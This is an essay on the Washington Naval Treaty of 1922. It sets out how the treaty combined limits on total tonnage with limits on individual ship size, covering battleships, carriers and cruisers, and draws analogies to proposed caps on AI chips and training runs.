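# The Washington Naval Treaty's limits on ship size and on total tonnage, and what they suggest for limits on AI chips and training runs

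## The 1922 treaty and its two kinds of limit

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the navies of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. Delegates signed it on 6 February 1922, at the end of a conference that had opened in Washington on 12 November 1921. Tadashi Nakatani's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (1914-1918-online, 2021) describes the treaty as the first naval disarmament treaty to put practical limits on both the total tonnage and the quality of the great powers' main warships.

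The treaty set two kinds of limit, one on a country's total tonnage in a class of ship and one on the size of each ship. Battleships and aircraft carriers were subject to both, but cruisers were subject only to the limit on individual size.

### Ships and their measures

A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside when afloat, which equals the ship's own weight. The treaty measured it in tons of 2,240 pounds, with the ship ready for sea but without its fuel. A gun's calibre is the diameter of its bore, which served as the measure of the gun's power.

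The treaty defined a capital ship as any new warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun above 8 inches. In practice this meant a battleship or a battlecruiser, which had similar guns but gave up armour for speed. An aircraft carrier was a warship above 10,000 tons designed solely to carry aircraft and built so that they could take off from it and land on it. A cruiser was a fast warship, smaller than a capital ship, used for scouting and for protecting or raiding trade. A destroyer was a fast ship, smaller than a cruiser and armed with torpedoes, that escorted bigger ships and hunted submarines. Submarines attacked from under water, and Germany had used them to great effect against merchant shipping in the First World War.

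### The building race of 1919 to 1921

In August 1916 the US Congress authorised 156 new warships, 16 of them capital ships, to give the country a navy as strong as any other. When the United States entered the First World War, it turned to building destroyers instead, so most of the capital ships were still unfinished when the war ended. President Woodrow Wilson wanted them partly as leverage over Britain, according to John Maurer's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). At the Paris peace conference, Wilson's adviser Edward House warned the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, that a naval rivalry would leave their countries facing each other as Britain and Germany had.

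Japan had its own plan, the "eight-eight" programme of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Its naval leaders had regarded the United States as a potential enemy since 1907 and wanted a fleet that could defeat an American advance across the Pacific. Britain at first cancelled three sister ships of the battlecruiser *Hood*, hoping that the Americans would slow down in return. They did not, and in the winter of 1920-21 Lloyd George's government reluctantly decided to compete.

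The race was expensive, though the figures quoted for it measure different things. By late 1921, the United States had spent over $330 million on 15 capital ships that were still unfinished. In 1919, Admiral Jellicoe estimated that it would cost Britain £14 million a year just to operate a Pacific fleet of 16 capital ships, about enough to match Japan's front line. A contemporary commentary, Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), put Japan's recent naval spending at nearly half of its national revenue, against less than a tenth for the United States. These shares are a commentator's claim, not a budget account, but it is believable that Japan spent the larger share, since it was trying to keep up with a far larger economy.

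Thomas Buckley, in another chapter of the volume that Goldstein and Maurer edited, estimates that if all three countries had completed their original programmes, the ratio of their capital ship tonnage in 1928 would have been 10 for the United States, 11 for Britain and 9 for Japan. All this spending would therefore have given no country much of a lead. Completion was far from certain, however. President Warren Harding's administration, which took office in 1921, seriously doubted that Congress would vote the money to finish the American ships.

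### Hughes's proposal to stop

Nine governments sent delegations to Washington because the agenda also covered China and the Pacific, but only the five naval powers negotiated the naval treaty. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, took the chair on the first day, and the delegates expected a speech of welcome. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts that he instead presented a detailed plan naming the ships each country should give up.

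The Senate printed the speech and the plan together as Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). The United States would scrap its 15 unfinished capital ships and 15 older ones, 845,740 tons in all. Britain would give up four planned ships and 19 old ones, or 583,375 tons. Japan would give up seven new ships and ten old ones, or 448,928 tons, and would also drop eight more that it had not yet begun. No country would start a new capital ship for ten years. After that, countries could replace old ships with new ones of up to 35,000 tons each. The Spectator (1921) summarised the eventual ceilings on total tonnage as 500,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 300,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3.

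Hughes had rejected a plan from the General Board of the US Navy, a panel of senior officers who advised the secretary of the navy. The Board had started from what the country needed in order to face Britain in the Atlantic and Japan in the western Pacific. It arrived at 1,000,000 tons of capital ships each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan, according to Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, objected that limits based on "naval needs" amounted to an increase in American armament, according to Douglas, in *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*. He and Captain William Pratt worked out a plan based on existing strength instead, and Hughes adopted it.

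In his speech, Hughes argued for basing limits on existing strength rather than need, because need has no natural stopping point. Any country can find grounds for another ship, its rivals can then claim the same right, and one programme leads to the next. Outsiders can count existing strength, and if every country stops building at once, none has to make its sacrifice alone.

The two American plans had the same ratio, since a million tons to 600,000 is also 5:3. The officers had wanted parity with Britain and a clear margin over Japan all along. Hughes kept the ratio but roughly halved the tonnage.

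Existing strength was also not quite as neutral a starting point as it sounded. Hughes's formula gave credit for work already done on unfinished ships, which suited the United States because it had so many. Nakatani reports in 1914-1918-online that the Japanese delegation initially maintained that the actual strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan were 147 to 100 to 70.5. On those numbers, Britain was well ahead and Japan already had the 70 per cent of American strength it was about to ask for.

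### The bargain over 5:5:3

Britain quickly accepted the main lines of the plan. Hughes was offering it equality, and the alternative was a race in which it might finish third. Most historians attribute the decision to money. Gamble (1993), in *Decline of the Dreadnought*, thinks this explanation is incomplete because the British cabinet had also lost confidence in the battleship after the war, which made it readier to overrule its admirals. The two explanations are compatible, since ministers looking for savings would be likely to cut a weapon they had begun to doubt.

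Japan was harder to satisfy. Its navy calculated that it needed at least 70 per cent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific, close to home. American officers had made much the same calculation, so they insisted on holding Japan to 60 per cent.

Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, sought a concession to offset the lower figure. Extracts from the minutes of his meeting with Hughes and the British delegate Arthur Balfour on 2 December 1921 survive in a later State Department paper, Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Kato still believed that Japan was entitled to 70 per cent, and he asked how he could justify 60 at home if he conceded it. One difficulty was the new battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had listed for scrapping although Japan had commissioned it two days before the meeting. The other was the alarm in Japan at any news of American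 fortifications on Pacific islands. He suggested that the United States stop adding to its defences at Guam, in the Philippines and in Hawaii, while Japan did the same on islands of its own.

Hughes also suggested a looser arrangement, under which either country could fortify after giving notice and the other could then leave the naval treaty. He was eventually willing to consider a freeze, provided Japan accepted both the American naval plan and the Four-Power Treaty, a pact on the Pacific that replaced Britain's alliance with Japan.

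The freeze became Article XIX. It barred new bases and fortifications on most American islands in the Pacific, at Hong Kong, on British islands east of 110 degrees longitude and on a list of Japanese islands that included Formosa. It did not cover Hawaii, which Kato had asked to include, or Singapore, which lies west of the 110-degree line.

Japan also kept *Mutsu*, and the other terms changed as a result. The United States could finish two battleships that it would otherwise have scrapped, and Britain could build two new ones, though each had to retire older ships in exchange. The tonnage ceilings rose by 5 per cent, from 500,000 to 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain and from 300,000 to 315,000 for Japan. Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) reports that the United States gave up 771,000 tons in the final settlement, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000.

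American naval officers thought their country had given up too much. Schofield (1923), in *Some Effects of the Washington Conference on American Naval Strategy*, complained that it had surrendered new ships and the right to build bases and received only goodwill. Without a developed base west of Hawaii, an American fleet would struggle to fight near Japan at all, so the freeze was worth more to Japan than the missing ten points might suggest. But it is doubtful that the United States would have built the bases. In the conversation Pell recorded, an admiral remarked that his country had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them, and a general called the islands indefensible.

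Hughes had left the figures for France and Italy open, and the conference settled them last. France asked for 3.5 to Britain's 5. After Hughes appealed personally to the French premier, France accepted 1.67 for capital ships, the same as Italy, but refused to apply the ratio to smaller vessels and submarines.

### What the treaty limited

A total limit, which historians call quantitative limitation, caps the number or combined tonnage of ships in one class that a country may hold. Within that cap, the country may build each ship as large as it likes. A unit limit, which historians call qualitative limitation, caps the size or armament of any single ship but does not restrict how many ships a country builds.

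The figures below come from the treaty text in Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). The columns for the five powers show total limits, in tons of standard displacement. The last two columns show unit limits.

| Class | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy | Largest ship | Largest gun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
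| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 | 35,000 tons | 16 inches |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 27,000 tons (two per country could reach 33,000) | 8 inches |
| Cruisers | no total limit | no total limit | no total limit | no total limit | no total limit | 10,000 tons | 8 inches |
| Destroyers and submarines | no total limit | no total limit | no total limit | no total limit | no total limit | 10,000 tons | 8 inches |

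The ceilings on total capital ship tonnage applied to the fleets that countries would eventually have after replacing their existing ships. Until then, each country kept the ships listed for it by name, and Britain's 22 came to 580,450 tons, well above its ceiling.

The limiting articles do not mention cruisers by name. Cruisers fell under a general rule for all fighting ships except capital ships and carriers, and the 8-inch rule applied only to those begun after the treaty. Hughes had asked for much more. His plan limited cruisers and destroyers to a combined 450,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 270,000 for Japan, and it set separate totals for submarines. British and French objections defeated these limits, and carriers were the only smaller class in his plan that ended up with a total.

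Qualitative limitation is a treaty rule that caps the size of ships or guns. In a quality race, navies compete to build better ships rather than more of them. The two are easy to confuse, but the race can continue under the rule because a treaty caps only a few of a ship's many qualities. Schofield told American army officers in 1923 that the treaty had ended competition in certain specified respects and left it open "along all other lines".

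Schofield's best example was the range of guns. The treaty capped calibre at 16 inches but did not limit range. Thirteen of the 18 American capital ships could not raise their guns far enough to fire much beyond 20,000 yards, whereas ships with aircraft to observe where the shells landed could fire effectively at more than 30,000. Schofield wanted to alter the mountings. He estimated that this would triple the fleet's effectiveness at long range for less than a sixth of the price of a new battleship, and he did not think it would breach the treaty. The British disagreed, and Braisted describes the quarrel that followed as acrimonious.

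The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, when the governments deposited their ratifications in Washington. It could not expire before 31 December 1936, and would expire then only if a party had given two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934.

The treaty comes up today because proposals for AI agreements would limit how many specialised chips a country or company may hold, the size of any one training run (a continuous computation that produces or updates an AI model), or both. A cap on chips would be a total limit, like the treaty's cap on tonnage, and a cap on each training run would be a unit limit, like its cap on ship size.

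## Total and unit limits together: battleships and aircraft carriers

A navy subject to both limits had to meet two conditions at once. Call the total limit T, the unit limit d, and the sizes of the navy's ships s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. Then:

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ ≤ T

sᵢ ≤ d for every ship i

Together, the two limits set a minimum number of ships for any navy that uses its whole allowance. If the total limit is T tons and no ship can exceed d tons, a navy needs at least T/d ships to reach its total. The limit for each capital ship was 35,000 tons, so the United States and the British Empire each needed at least 525,000/35,000 = 15 capital ships to fill their totals. Japan, with 315,000 tons, needed at least 9, and France and Italy, with 175,000 tons each, needed at least 5 each.

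These whole numbers are probably deliberate. The final ceilings are exact multiples of the largest permitted ship's tonnage, while Hughes's original ceilings of 500,000 and 300,000 tons were not. But 15, 9 and 5 are minimums, because a navy could divide its total among more, smaller ships.

### Taking away one limit at a time

If the treaty had kept the total of 525,000 tons but dropped the unit limit, a navy could have built 15 ships of 35,000 tons, 12 of 43,750 or 10 of 52,500. A bigger ship can carry heavier guns and thicker armour, so each navy has a reason to make its next ship somewhat larger than its rival's last one. The total weight of the fleets stays the same, but the number of ships falls and existing ships go out of date sooner. However, ten ships can be in fewer places than 15, and losing one removes a tenth of the fleet. A rational navy would stop enlarging its ships when these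 drawbacks outweighed the extra power. In 1921 that point seems to have been above 35,000 tons, because Britain already had *Hood* at 41,200 and was planning more ships over the limit.

If the treaty had kept the unit limit and dropped the total, navies would have kept building the best ships they could within 35,000 tons until they ran out of money or shipyards. The 5:5:3 ratio would also have disappeared, because it was a ratio between totals. This was the case for cruisers, since the treaty limited the size of each one but not their total tonnage.

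Under both limits, a navy can gain only by fitting more into each ship or by dividing its total tonnage, T, differently. The unit limit, d, has an effect only if the navy would otherwise build ships larger than d. In that case it builds them at d and ends up with T/d ships. If it prefers smaller ships, the number of ships is T divided by the size it prefers.

A navy could meet both conditions and still replace every ship every five years, and its rivals would have to do the same or fall behind. The treaty therefore needed rules about when a country could build new ships.

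### Replacement, the building holiday and scrapping

Under the treaty text in Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, a country could replace a capital ship or carrier 20 years after its completion, and could normally start building the replacement after 17. For a navy of 525,000 tons, a 20-year life means replacing 26,250 tons a year on average, or three ships of the maximum size every four years. The treaty also set a building holiday, during which no country could start a capital ship for ten years from 12 November 1921, apart from two British ships and some French and Italian tonnage. A country could replace a ship lost by accident at once.

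The ceilings in Article IV applied only to this replacement tonnage, and the fleets that countries kept in the meantime did not match them. Once the exchanges over *Mutsu* were complete, the United States would hold 18 ships totaling 525,850 tons and the British Empire 20 ships totaling 558,950 tons, almost 34,000 above its ceiling. Japan's ten ships came to about 300,000 tons, a little below its ceiling. These figures are not strictly comparable, because finished ships kept the tonnage their own country had given them, and the common measure, standard displacement, applied only to ships completed later.

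A table for each country set out how it would get from its list of ships to its tonnage ceiling. In the copies on the online archive ibiblio, the American table has the first two keels laid in 1931 and the fifteenth in 1939. By 1942 every older ship would be gone and the fleet would consist of 15 ships of 35,000 tons. The British table also ends at 15 ships, and the Japanese table, with one keel laid a year, ends at nine. So for these three countries T/d was the planned size of the fleet as well as the minimum. The American navy would have gone from 18 capital ships to 15 without giving up significant tonnage, because the average ship would have grown from about 29,000 tons to 35,000.

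France and Italy kept the right to decide how many ships to build within their total tonnage. A note to the French table on ibiblio reserves France's right to use its tonnage as it thought best, provided that no ship exceeded 35,000 tons and the fleet stayed within the total. Italy made the same reservation. The Italian table, in a scan held by the New Zealand archive Papers Past, allots 45,000 tons to 1932, which must have meant more than one ship because of the 35,000-ton limit.

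France used this freedom. By March 1935 it had laid down two ships of roughly 26,500 tons each, 53,000 tons in total, and was proposing to add one of 35,000. Sir Bolton Eyres-Monsell, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament that this was within France's rights (Hansard, 1935). The first two ships left France 122,000 tons, which would take at least four more ships to fill. Starting with two smaller ships had therefore raised the minimum number of ships needed to use its full tonnage from five to six.

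Eyres-Monsell added that Britain wanted an international agreement to reduce the size of capital ships substantially. If every country accepted a limit of 25,000 tons, Britain could have 21 ships within the same total tonnage. But it needed the other countries to agree, because if it built such ships alone, each might have to face one of 35,000 tons.

The parties never followed the replacement tables as printed. In the London treaty of 1930, they agreed not to lay down replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, according to the text on NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. France and Italy could still build the ships that the earlier treaty had allowed them to start in 1927 and 1929. For the United States, Britain and Japan, the agreement extended the ten-year building holiday to 15 years.

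The complete halt to building battleships did terrible damage to the private British firms that built them, according to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018). Admiral David Beatty, one of the British delegates, had argued unsuccessfully for continuing to build at a slower pace, which would have avoided this damage. A halt saves more money at first and is easier for other countries to check, since any new keel is a breach, but specialised shipyards cannot easily survive 15 years without orders.

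The scrapping rules had to stop a country from secretly keeping a ship it had promised to give up. If the treaty condemned a ship outright, the owner had six months from the treaty taking effect to remove the guns, ammunition, range-finders, torpedoes and wireless, plus either all the main engines or the side armour and armoured command post. Within 18 months, the owner had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it permanently into a target. A country could keep only one target ship at a time.

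When a new ship replaced an old one, the owner had to start disarming the old one by the day the new one was complete. If construction ran late, the disarming had to start within four years of laying the new keel, so a navy could not keep both ships by finishing the new one slowly. It also could not sell or give the old ship to a foreign navy. The parties also promised not to build warships for other countries above the limits they had accepted for themselves.

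### *Hood*, *Nelson* and *Rodney*

*Hood* was the clearest exception to the unit limit, which applied only to new ships. She was the largest existing ship, at 41,200 tons, and Britain's list let it keep her. The British table did not schedule her for scrapping until 1941, and until then the limit protected her lead by preventing any party from building her equal.

*Hood* also mattered to the bargaining over *Mutsu*. The delegates judged ships partly by whether they were designed after the battle of Jutland in 1916, the largest clash of battleships in the First World War. Hughes's plan left each of the three main navies with one such ship (Britain's *Hood*, America's *Maryland* and Japan's *Nagato*), and keeping *Mutsu* would give Japan two. Balfour argued that Britain did not really have one, since *Hood*'s designers had begun before Jutland and altered the plans afterwards.

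Shortly before the conference, Britain had ordered four battlecruisers of the new and much larger G3 design. The history website Navy General Board (unrelated to the American panel of that name) reports a consensus among historians that these orders were meant for bargaining and that the Treasury never intended to pay for the ships. On 13 December 1921 Balfour proposed to build two of them as compensation for *Mutsu* and the American ships, and offered to scrap more old ships in return. Kato was willing to agree on his own responsibility. Hughes refused because two ships of that size would upset the balance of tonnage between Britain and the United States. He insisted on a limit of 35,000 tons per ship, and Balfour gave way the next day.

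Britain had to scrap *Thunderer*, *King George V*, *Ajax* and *Centurion* when its two new ships, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, were complete. It would exchange 91,500 tons of old ships for 70,000 tons of new ones. *Nelson* and *Rodney* entered service in 1927.

Austen Chamberlain, giving the government's reasons to the House of Commons in May 1922, argued that *Mutsu* had disturbed the balance of the American plan and that the United States had felt bound to complete two more modern ships of its own (Hansard, 1922). He said Britain then had "no alternative" but to build two as well if it was to preserve the ratios. In December the navy minister, Leo Amery, said the United States would have five ships designed with the lessons of Jutland, including two still under construction (Hansard, 1922). By his count, Japan would have two and Britain would have only *Hood*, whose design partly reflected those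 lessons.

Because of the ratio, a concession to one navy gave the others a claim to something equivalent, which is why one Japanese ship led to four more. The unit limit kept the compensation small. Without it, Britain could have answered *Mutsu* with two G3s, and the Americans and Japanese would then have had a reason to plan ships to match.

### How the United States divided its carrier tonnage

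Carriers were new in 1922, and navies did not yet know how large a good one should be. According to Tangredi (2021), in *Sizing the Carriers*, the exception that allowed each country two carriers of up to 33,000 tons came from the American delegation. The US Navy wanted to convert two battlecruisers that it would otherwise have had to scrap, and the conference adopted the 33,000-ton figure because the navy expected the converted ships to be about that size. The two ships, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, were actually closer to 36,000 tons, which the United States justified by a treaty allowance for modernising older ships.

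At their official size, the Lexington and Saratoga used 66,000 of the American 135,000 tons, leaving 69,000. The navy could use the rest for three ships (two at the ordinary limit of 27,000 tons and one of 15,000) or for a larger number of smaller ships. Rear Admiral William Moffett, who ran the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, argued that many small carriers provide more flight deck than a few large ones. He proposed five ships of 13,800 tons, the smallest size that could carry an acceptable deck, which together would use exactly the remaining 69,000 tons.

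Cost was another reason to build small carriers. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* had each cost more than $40 million, over twice the sum originally authorised (Alvey 2023, *Fleet Carrier in Name or Fact*). In 1927 the General Board recommended building one 13,800-ton carrier a year, and the president approved the plan that December. In January 1928 the navy's senior officer told a congressional committee that the five planned ships would bring the United States to its tonnage limit, but that it could still build any number of carriers below 10,000 tons each (*United States Navy*, a news report in Papers Past). The treaty did not define such ships as carriers, so they did not count towards the total. Japan used this exemption to build the small carrier *Ryujo*.

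Here the total limit served as a target as well as a ceiling. Tangredi writes that Congress had never shown any interest in a carrier fleet of 135,000 tons, and that the navy used the treaty figure to argue that the country should build up to parity. The argument worked, but slowly. In February 1929, Congress authorised only one of the five ships, the future *Ranger*.

Even the lowest bid for *Ranger* was about $2.2 million over budget, and the navy left out catapults and torpedoes, among other things, to save money. MacDonald's *Carriers from the Keel* gives her size as 14,500 tons when she entered service in 1934, 700 more than planned. Five ships of that size would have needed 72,500 tons, so Moffett's plan would no longer have fitted within the remaining treaty tonnage, even if Congress had been willing to pay for it.

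By then the navy had changed its mind anyway. A May 1931 memorandum in the Bureau of Aeronautics listed what the next carriers should have that *Ranger* lacked: a speed of 32.5 knots (compared with the 29.4 planned for *Ranger*), better underwater protection against torpedoes and bombs, an armoured deck over the engines, magazines and aircraft fuel, and four fast lifts. These improvements add weight, and before *Ranger* was launched the General Board concluded that an effective carrier needed at least 20,000 tons. In September 1932 it asked for two of that size.

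Tangredi also cites studies from the period which estimated that an extra 4,000 tons would let a carrier take 15 more aircraft, and concludes that larger carriers were better value. That conclusion does not follow from the aircraft numbers alone. The estimate works out at about 267 tons for each additional aircraft, while *Ranger* carried 75 aircraft on 14,500 tons, or about 193 tons each. At its fully loaded weight of around 18,000 tons, the figure is still only 240. Moffett's original argument would have held if only aircraft per ton had mattered. The case for larger carriers rested mainly on speed, protection and room for the bigger aircraft expected soon.

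Accounts differ on how badly *Ranger* turned out. Tangredi treats her as a failed experiment that the navy kept out of the Pacific war because of her weaknesses. Alvey replies that this verdict relies heavily on a single letter from 1931, which historians have repeated from one another. Alvey also cites wartime orders showing that commanders in the Pacific held her ready for emergency combat. Alvey has the better evidence on her wartime reputation. But the navy's preference for a larger design does not depend on that reputation, because the General Board had asked for 20,000 tons two years before *Ranger* entered service.

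The government used public works money to build the two larger ships, *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*, at 19,800 tons each. The table shows how much tonnage remained after each step. It uses MacDonald's figures for the ships built as carriers and the official figure for the two conversions.

| Ship | Entered service | Tons | Left of 135,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Lexington* and *Saratoga* | 1927 | 66,000 | 69,000 |
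| *Ranger* | 1934 | 14,500 | 54,500 |
| *Yorktown* and *Enterprise* | 1937 and 1938 | 39,600 | 14,900 |
| *Wasp* | 1940 | 14,700 | 200 |

For *Wasp*, the navy therefore returned to almost the size of *Ranger*. Tangredi attributes this to the government approving her in 1934, before *Ranger* had proved inadequate. MacDonald says that she had to fit into the remaining total tonnage, which was too small for a third *Yorktown*. MacDonald's explanation is more convincing, since the navy had already decided that it wanted larger ships.

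The sum leaves out *Langley*, a converted coal ship that the navy used for its early experiments. MacDonald and Tangredi both write that *Langley* did not count towards the total, because the treaty classed existing carriers as experimental. The wording of Article VIII is narrower, letting a country replace such ships at any age but only within the total.

The United States ended up with six carriers, one more than the fewest that could have used its full tonnage allowance. The ordinary unit limit of 27,000 tons had no effect on the four it built from scratch, since the largest was more than 7,000 tons below it. The limit on total tonnage forced the navy to choose between larger carriers and more of them.

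### Japan's choice within 81,000 tons

Japan started the same way with a smaller allowance, converting *Akagi* and *Kaga*, two unfinished ships on its scrapping list, into large carriers. At the full 33,000 tons each, they would have left 15,000 tons, enough for one ship the size of *Ranger*. At 27,000 tons each, they would have left 27,000. Either way, the two ships took up most of Japan's total, whereas the American pair took up just under half of the American total.

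According to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), Japan ordered two more carriers after *Ryujo*, *Soryu* and *Hiryu*, in the mid-1930s. Even on the more generous assumption about *Akagi* and *Kaga*, Japan could not have built two equal ships of more than 13,500 tons each without exceeding its total tonnage limit. Moffett had arrived at a similar size by dividing the remaining American tonnage by five.

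After the treaty expired, Japan laid down two 25,000-ton carriers, *Shokaku* in 1937 and *Zuikaku* in 1938. Somogyi and Blanton credit these ships with successfully balancing aircraft, speed and protection, which designers had not managed under the treaty. The treaty's unit limit would have allowed carriers of this size, but Japan had too little of its total tonnage left to build two while the treaty was in force.

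## A unit limit without a total: the 10,000-ton cruisers

Hughes's original proposal, in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, set a total tonnage for each navy's cruisers and destroyers and capped their guns at 8 inches, but it did not limit the size of individual cruisers. The conference dropped these totals, and the treaty instead limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons.

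### How the conference lost the totals

Hughes treated capital ships as the measure of a navy and allowed each country smaller ships in proportion. He proposed 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 tons for Japan, or 0.9 tons for every ton of capital ship. For submarines, he proposed 90,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 54,000 tons for Japan, or 0.18 tons for every ton of capital ship. A navy above its total could keep the extra ships until they reached replacement age, which was 17 years for cruisers and 12 for destroyers and submarines.

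Britain disliked both totals. Three days after Hughes's speech, Balfour accepted the capital ship ratio but said the submarine figure was too high. According to Douglas, Britain also wanted complete freedom to build cruisers because it had to escort the trade of a worldwide empire. It thought it needed 70 of them (Naval Gazing, 2018). Even at a modest 6,000 tons each, 70 cruisers would have used 420,000 of Britain's 450,000 tons, leaving only 30,000 for destroyers.

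Britain proposed abolishing submarines. On 22 December, Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the British navy, offered to scrap all 80,000 tons of British submarines, the largest submarine fleet in the world, if the other powers scrapped theirs. He argued that the submarine was useful mainly for sinking merchant ships, and that the conference was about to let this one class grow while it cut the others. The British also pointed out that Germany had kept an average of only nine or ten submarines at work near the British coast at any one time during the war, and that Britain had needed at least 3,000 vessels to deal with them.

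No other delegation agreed to abolish submarines. Albert Sarraut, for France, described them as a good defence for a country without a large fleet of battleships. Hanihara Masanao, for Japan, replied that any weapon could become illegitimate if countries used it without restriction. The Americans wanted submarines to help them hold their distant islands in the Pacific. On 24 December Hughes closed the debate on abolition and proposed lower totals. The United States and Britain would have 60,000 tons each, while France, Japan and Italy would stay at what they already had, about 31,000 tons each for France and Japan and 21,000 for Italy. Britain accepted at once. Japan insisted on its original 54,000 tons, and the French delegates sent the figures to Paris.

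France replied on 28 December, accepting 175,000 tons of capital ships but demanding the right to 90,000 tons of submarines and 330,000 tons of other auxiliary craft, according to the official account in Papers Past's *Naval Pact*. (Douglas prints the second figure as 350,000.) Under Hughes's proportions, a country with 175,000 tons of capital ships would have been allowed about 31,500 tons of submarines and 157,500 tons of cruisers and destroyers. France wanted nearly three times that tonnage of submarines and more than twice that tonnage of other auxiliary craft.

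Sarraut said France needed the ships to defend its coasts and colonies. Balfour did not believe him. He said a battle fleet of 175,000 tons could not need 90,000 tons of submarines to support it, so France must intend them for attacks on trade. He added that Britain would therefore reserve the right to build any auxiliary vessels it considered necessary. Hanihara said Japan would still have preferred Hughes's limits, but Hughes concluded that no agreement was possible.

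Many people at the conference blamed France for this, but Britain had wanted a free hand with cruisers since November, before France had named any figure. When Balfour first argued for abolishing submarines, Winston Churchill, then the colonial secretary, sent him a secret message saying that abolition had little chance. If it failed, Churchill wrote, Britain must insist on complete freedom over the number and type of all vessels under "say, 10,000 tons", even if the conference broke up as a result. Douglas concludes that the submarine was the key to any limit on the smaller classes, and it was certainly Britain's public reason for refusing one. A smaller French demand might have saved the submarine totals, but Britain probably would not have accepted a cruiser total anywhere near the one Hughes had proposed.

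### Where 10,000 tons and 8 inches came from

The conference set no total for cruisers, but it still needed to limit their size to make the totals for capital ships effective. Otherwise, a navy could have built a 20,000-ton ship with heavy guns, called it a cruiser and left it out of its total for capital ships. The treaty prevented this by setting the ceiling for cruisers, 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, at the point where its definition of a capital ship began.

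The committee gave up on submarines after a week of argument and turned the same day to these figures, which took about three days. Lee proposed a limit on the calibre of guns for cruisers and carriers, and the delegations approved but asked for time to consult their governments. By 31 December the proposal was 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Papers Past's *Washington Conference* reports that Admiral Kato accepted it for Japan, though he suggested that the powers also consider large merchant ships if the limit was to be effective. Admiral Acton accepted it for Italy, and only the French were still waiting for instructions.

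The 10,000-ton limit was easy to agree on because it was close to what the navies with the biggest cruisers already had or wanted. Naval Gazing traces it to Britain's Hawkins class, large cruisers with 7.5-inch guns designed during the war to hunt commerce raiders. An old encyclopedia entry reproduced on EncycloSearch calls them the Raleigh class and describes them as light cruisers of 10,000 tons. Britain would hardly have accepted a limit that prevented it from replacing its newest large cruisers with ships of the same size.

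The Americans proposed the 8-inch gun, which was in Hughes's plan on the first day. American officers thought the Hawkins class outclassed every cruiser they had, and they wanted something more powerful, with the range to operate across the Pacific. In 1920 the US General Board wanted thirty cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, according to Norman Friedman's history *British Cruisers*, as quoted in the online discussion *AHC/WI*. So the tonnage most likely came from both existing British ships and American plans, and the gun from American plans. Churchill's "say" suggests that a round number also appealed.

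### The cruisers that followed

Between September 1924 and February 1925, Britain, Japan, France and Italy laid down their first 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns. The United States followed in October 1926. The table lists the ships of this type that the five powers began between the signing of the treaty and the end of 1930, along with some smaller ships with the same guns. The tonnages are the governments' official round figures, some of which were false.

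| Country | Class | Ships | Laid down | Declared tons per ship | Main guns per ship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British Empire | Kent | 7 | 1924-25 | 10,000 | 8 |
| British Empire | London | 4 | 1926-27 | 10,000 | 8 |
| British Empire | Norfolk | 2 | 1927 | 10,000 | 8 |
| British Empire | *York* and *Exeter* | 2 | 1927-28 | 8,400 | 6 |
| Japan | Furutaka | 2 | 1922 | 7,100 | 6 |
| Japan | Aoba | 2 | 1924 | 7,100 | 6 |
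| Japan | Myoko | 4 | 1924-25 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Japan | Takao | 4 | 1927-28 | 10,000 | 10 |
| France | Duquesne | 2 | 1924-25 | 10,000 | 8 |
| France | Suffren | 4 | 1926-29 | 10,000 | 8 |
| Italy | Trento | 2 | 1925 | 10,000 | 8 |
| Italy | Zara | 3 | 1929-30 | 10,000 | 8 |
| Italy | *Bolzano* | 1 | 1930 | 10,000 | 8 |
| United States | Pensacola | 2 | 1926-27 | 10,000 | 10 |
| United States | Northampton | 6 | 1928 | 10,000 | 9 |
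| United States | Portland | 2 | 1930 | 10,000 | 9 |
| United States | New Orleans | 1 | 1930 | 10,000 | 9 |

The Japanese ships before the Takao class originally had 7.9-inch guns. The table covers 50 ships, and 44 were at the 10,000-ton limit: 13 of Britain's 15, eight of Japan's 12, and all the French, Italian and American ships.

In June 1927, when the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to discuss limits on the smaller classes, Time counted 14 of the new cruisers for Britain, four for Japan, three for France, two for Italy and two for the United States. For the same year, Braisted gives 13 building for the British Empire and eight building or projected for Japan. The counts probably differ because they include different ships. Time's four Japanese cruisers must be the Myoko class, and the other four in Braisted's figure are probably the Takao class, which Japan was just starting.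 Neither count includes the four smaller Japanese ships. Britain had laid down 12 by then, so both British figures must include ships it had only ordered or planned.

Whichever count is right, the United States was far behind. Congress had authorised eight of these cruisers in 1924, but the navy had laid down only two. Time put the price at about $10 million each, so catching up with Britain would have cost around $120 million. (The magazine's figure of at least $140 million is the price of all 14.) By February 1929, after the Geneva talks had failed, the number of American 8-inch cruisers built, building or authorised had risen to 23.

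### Guns, speed and armour within a fixed weight

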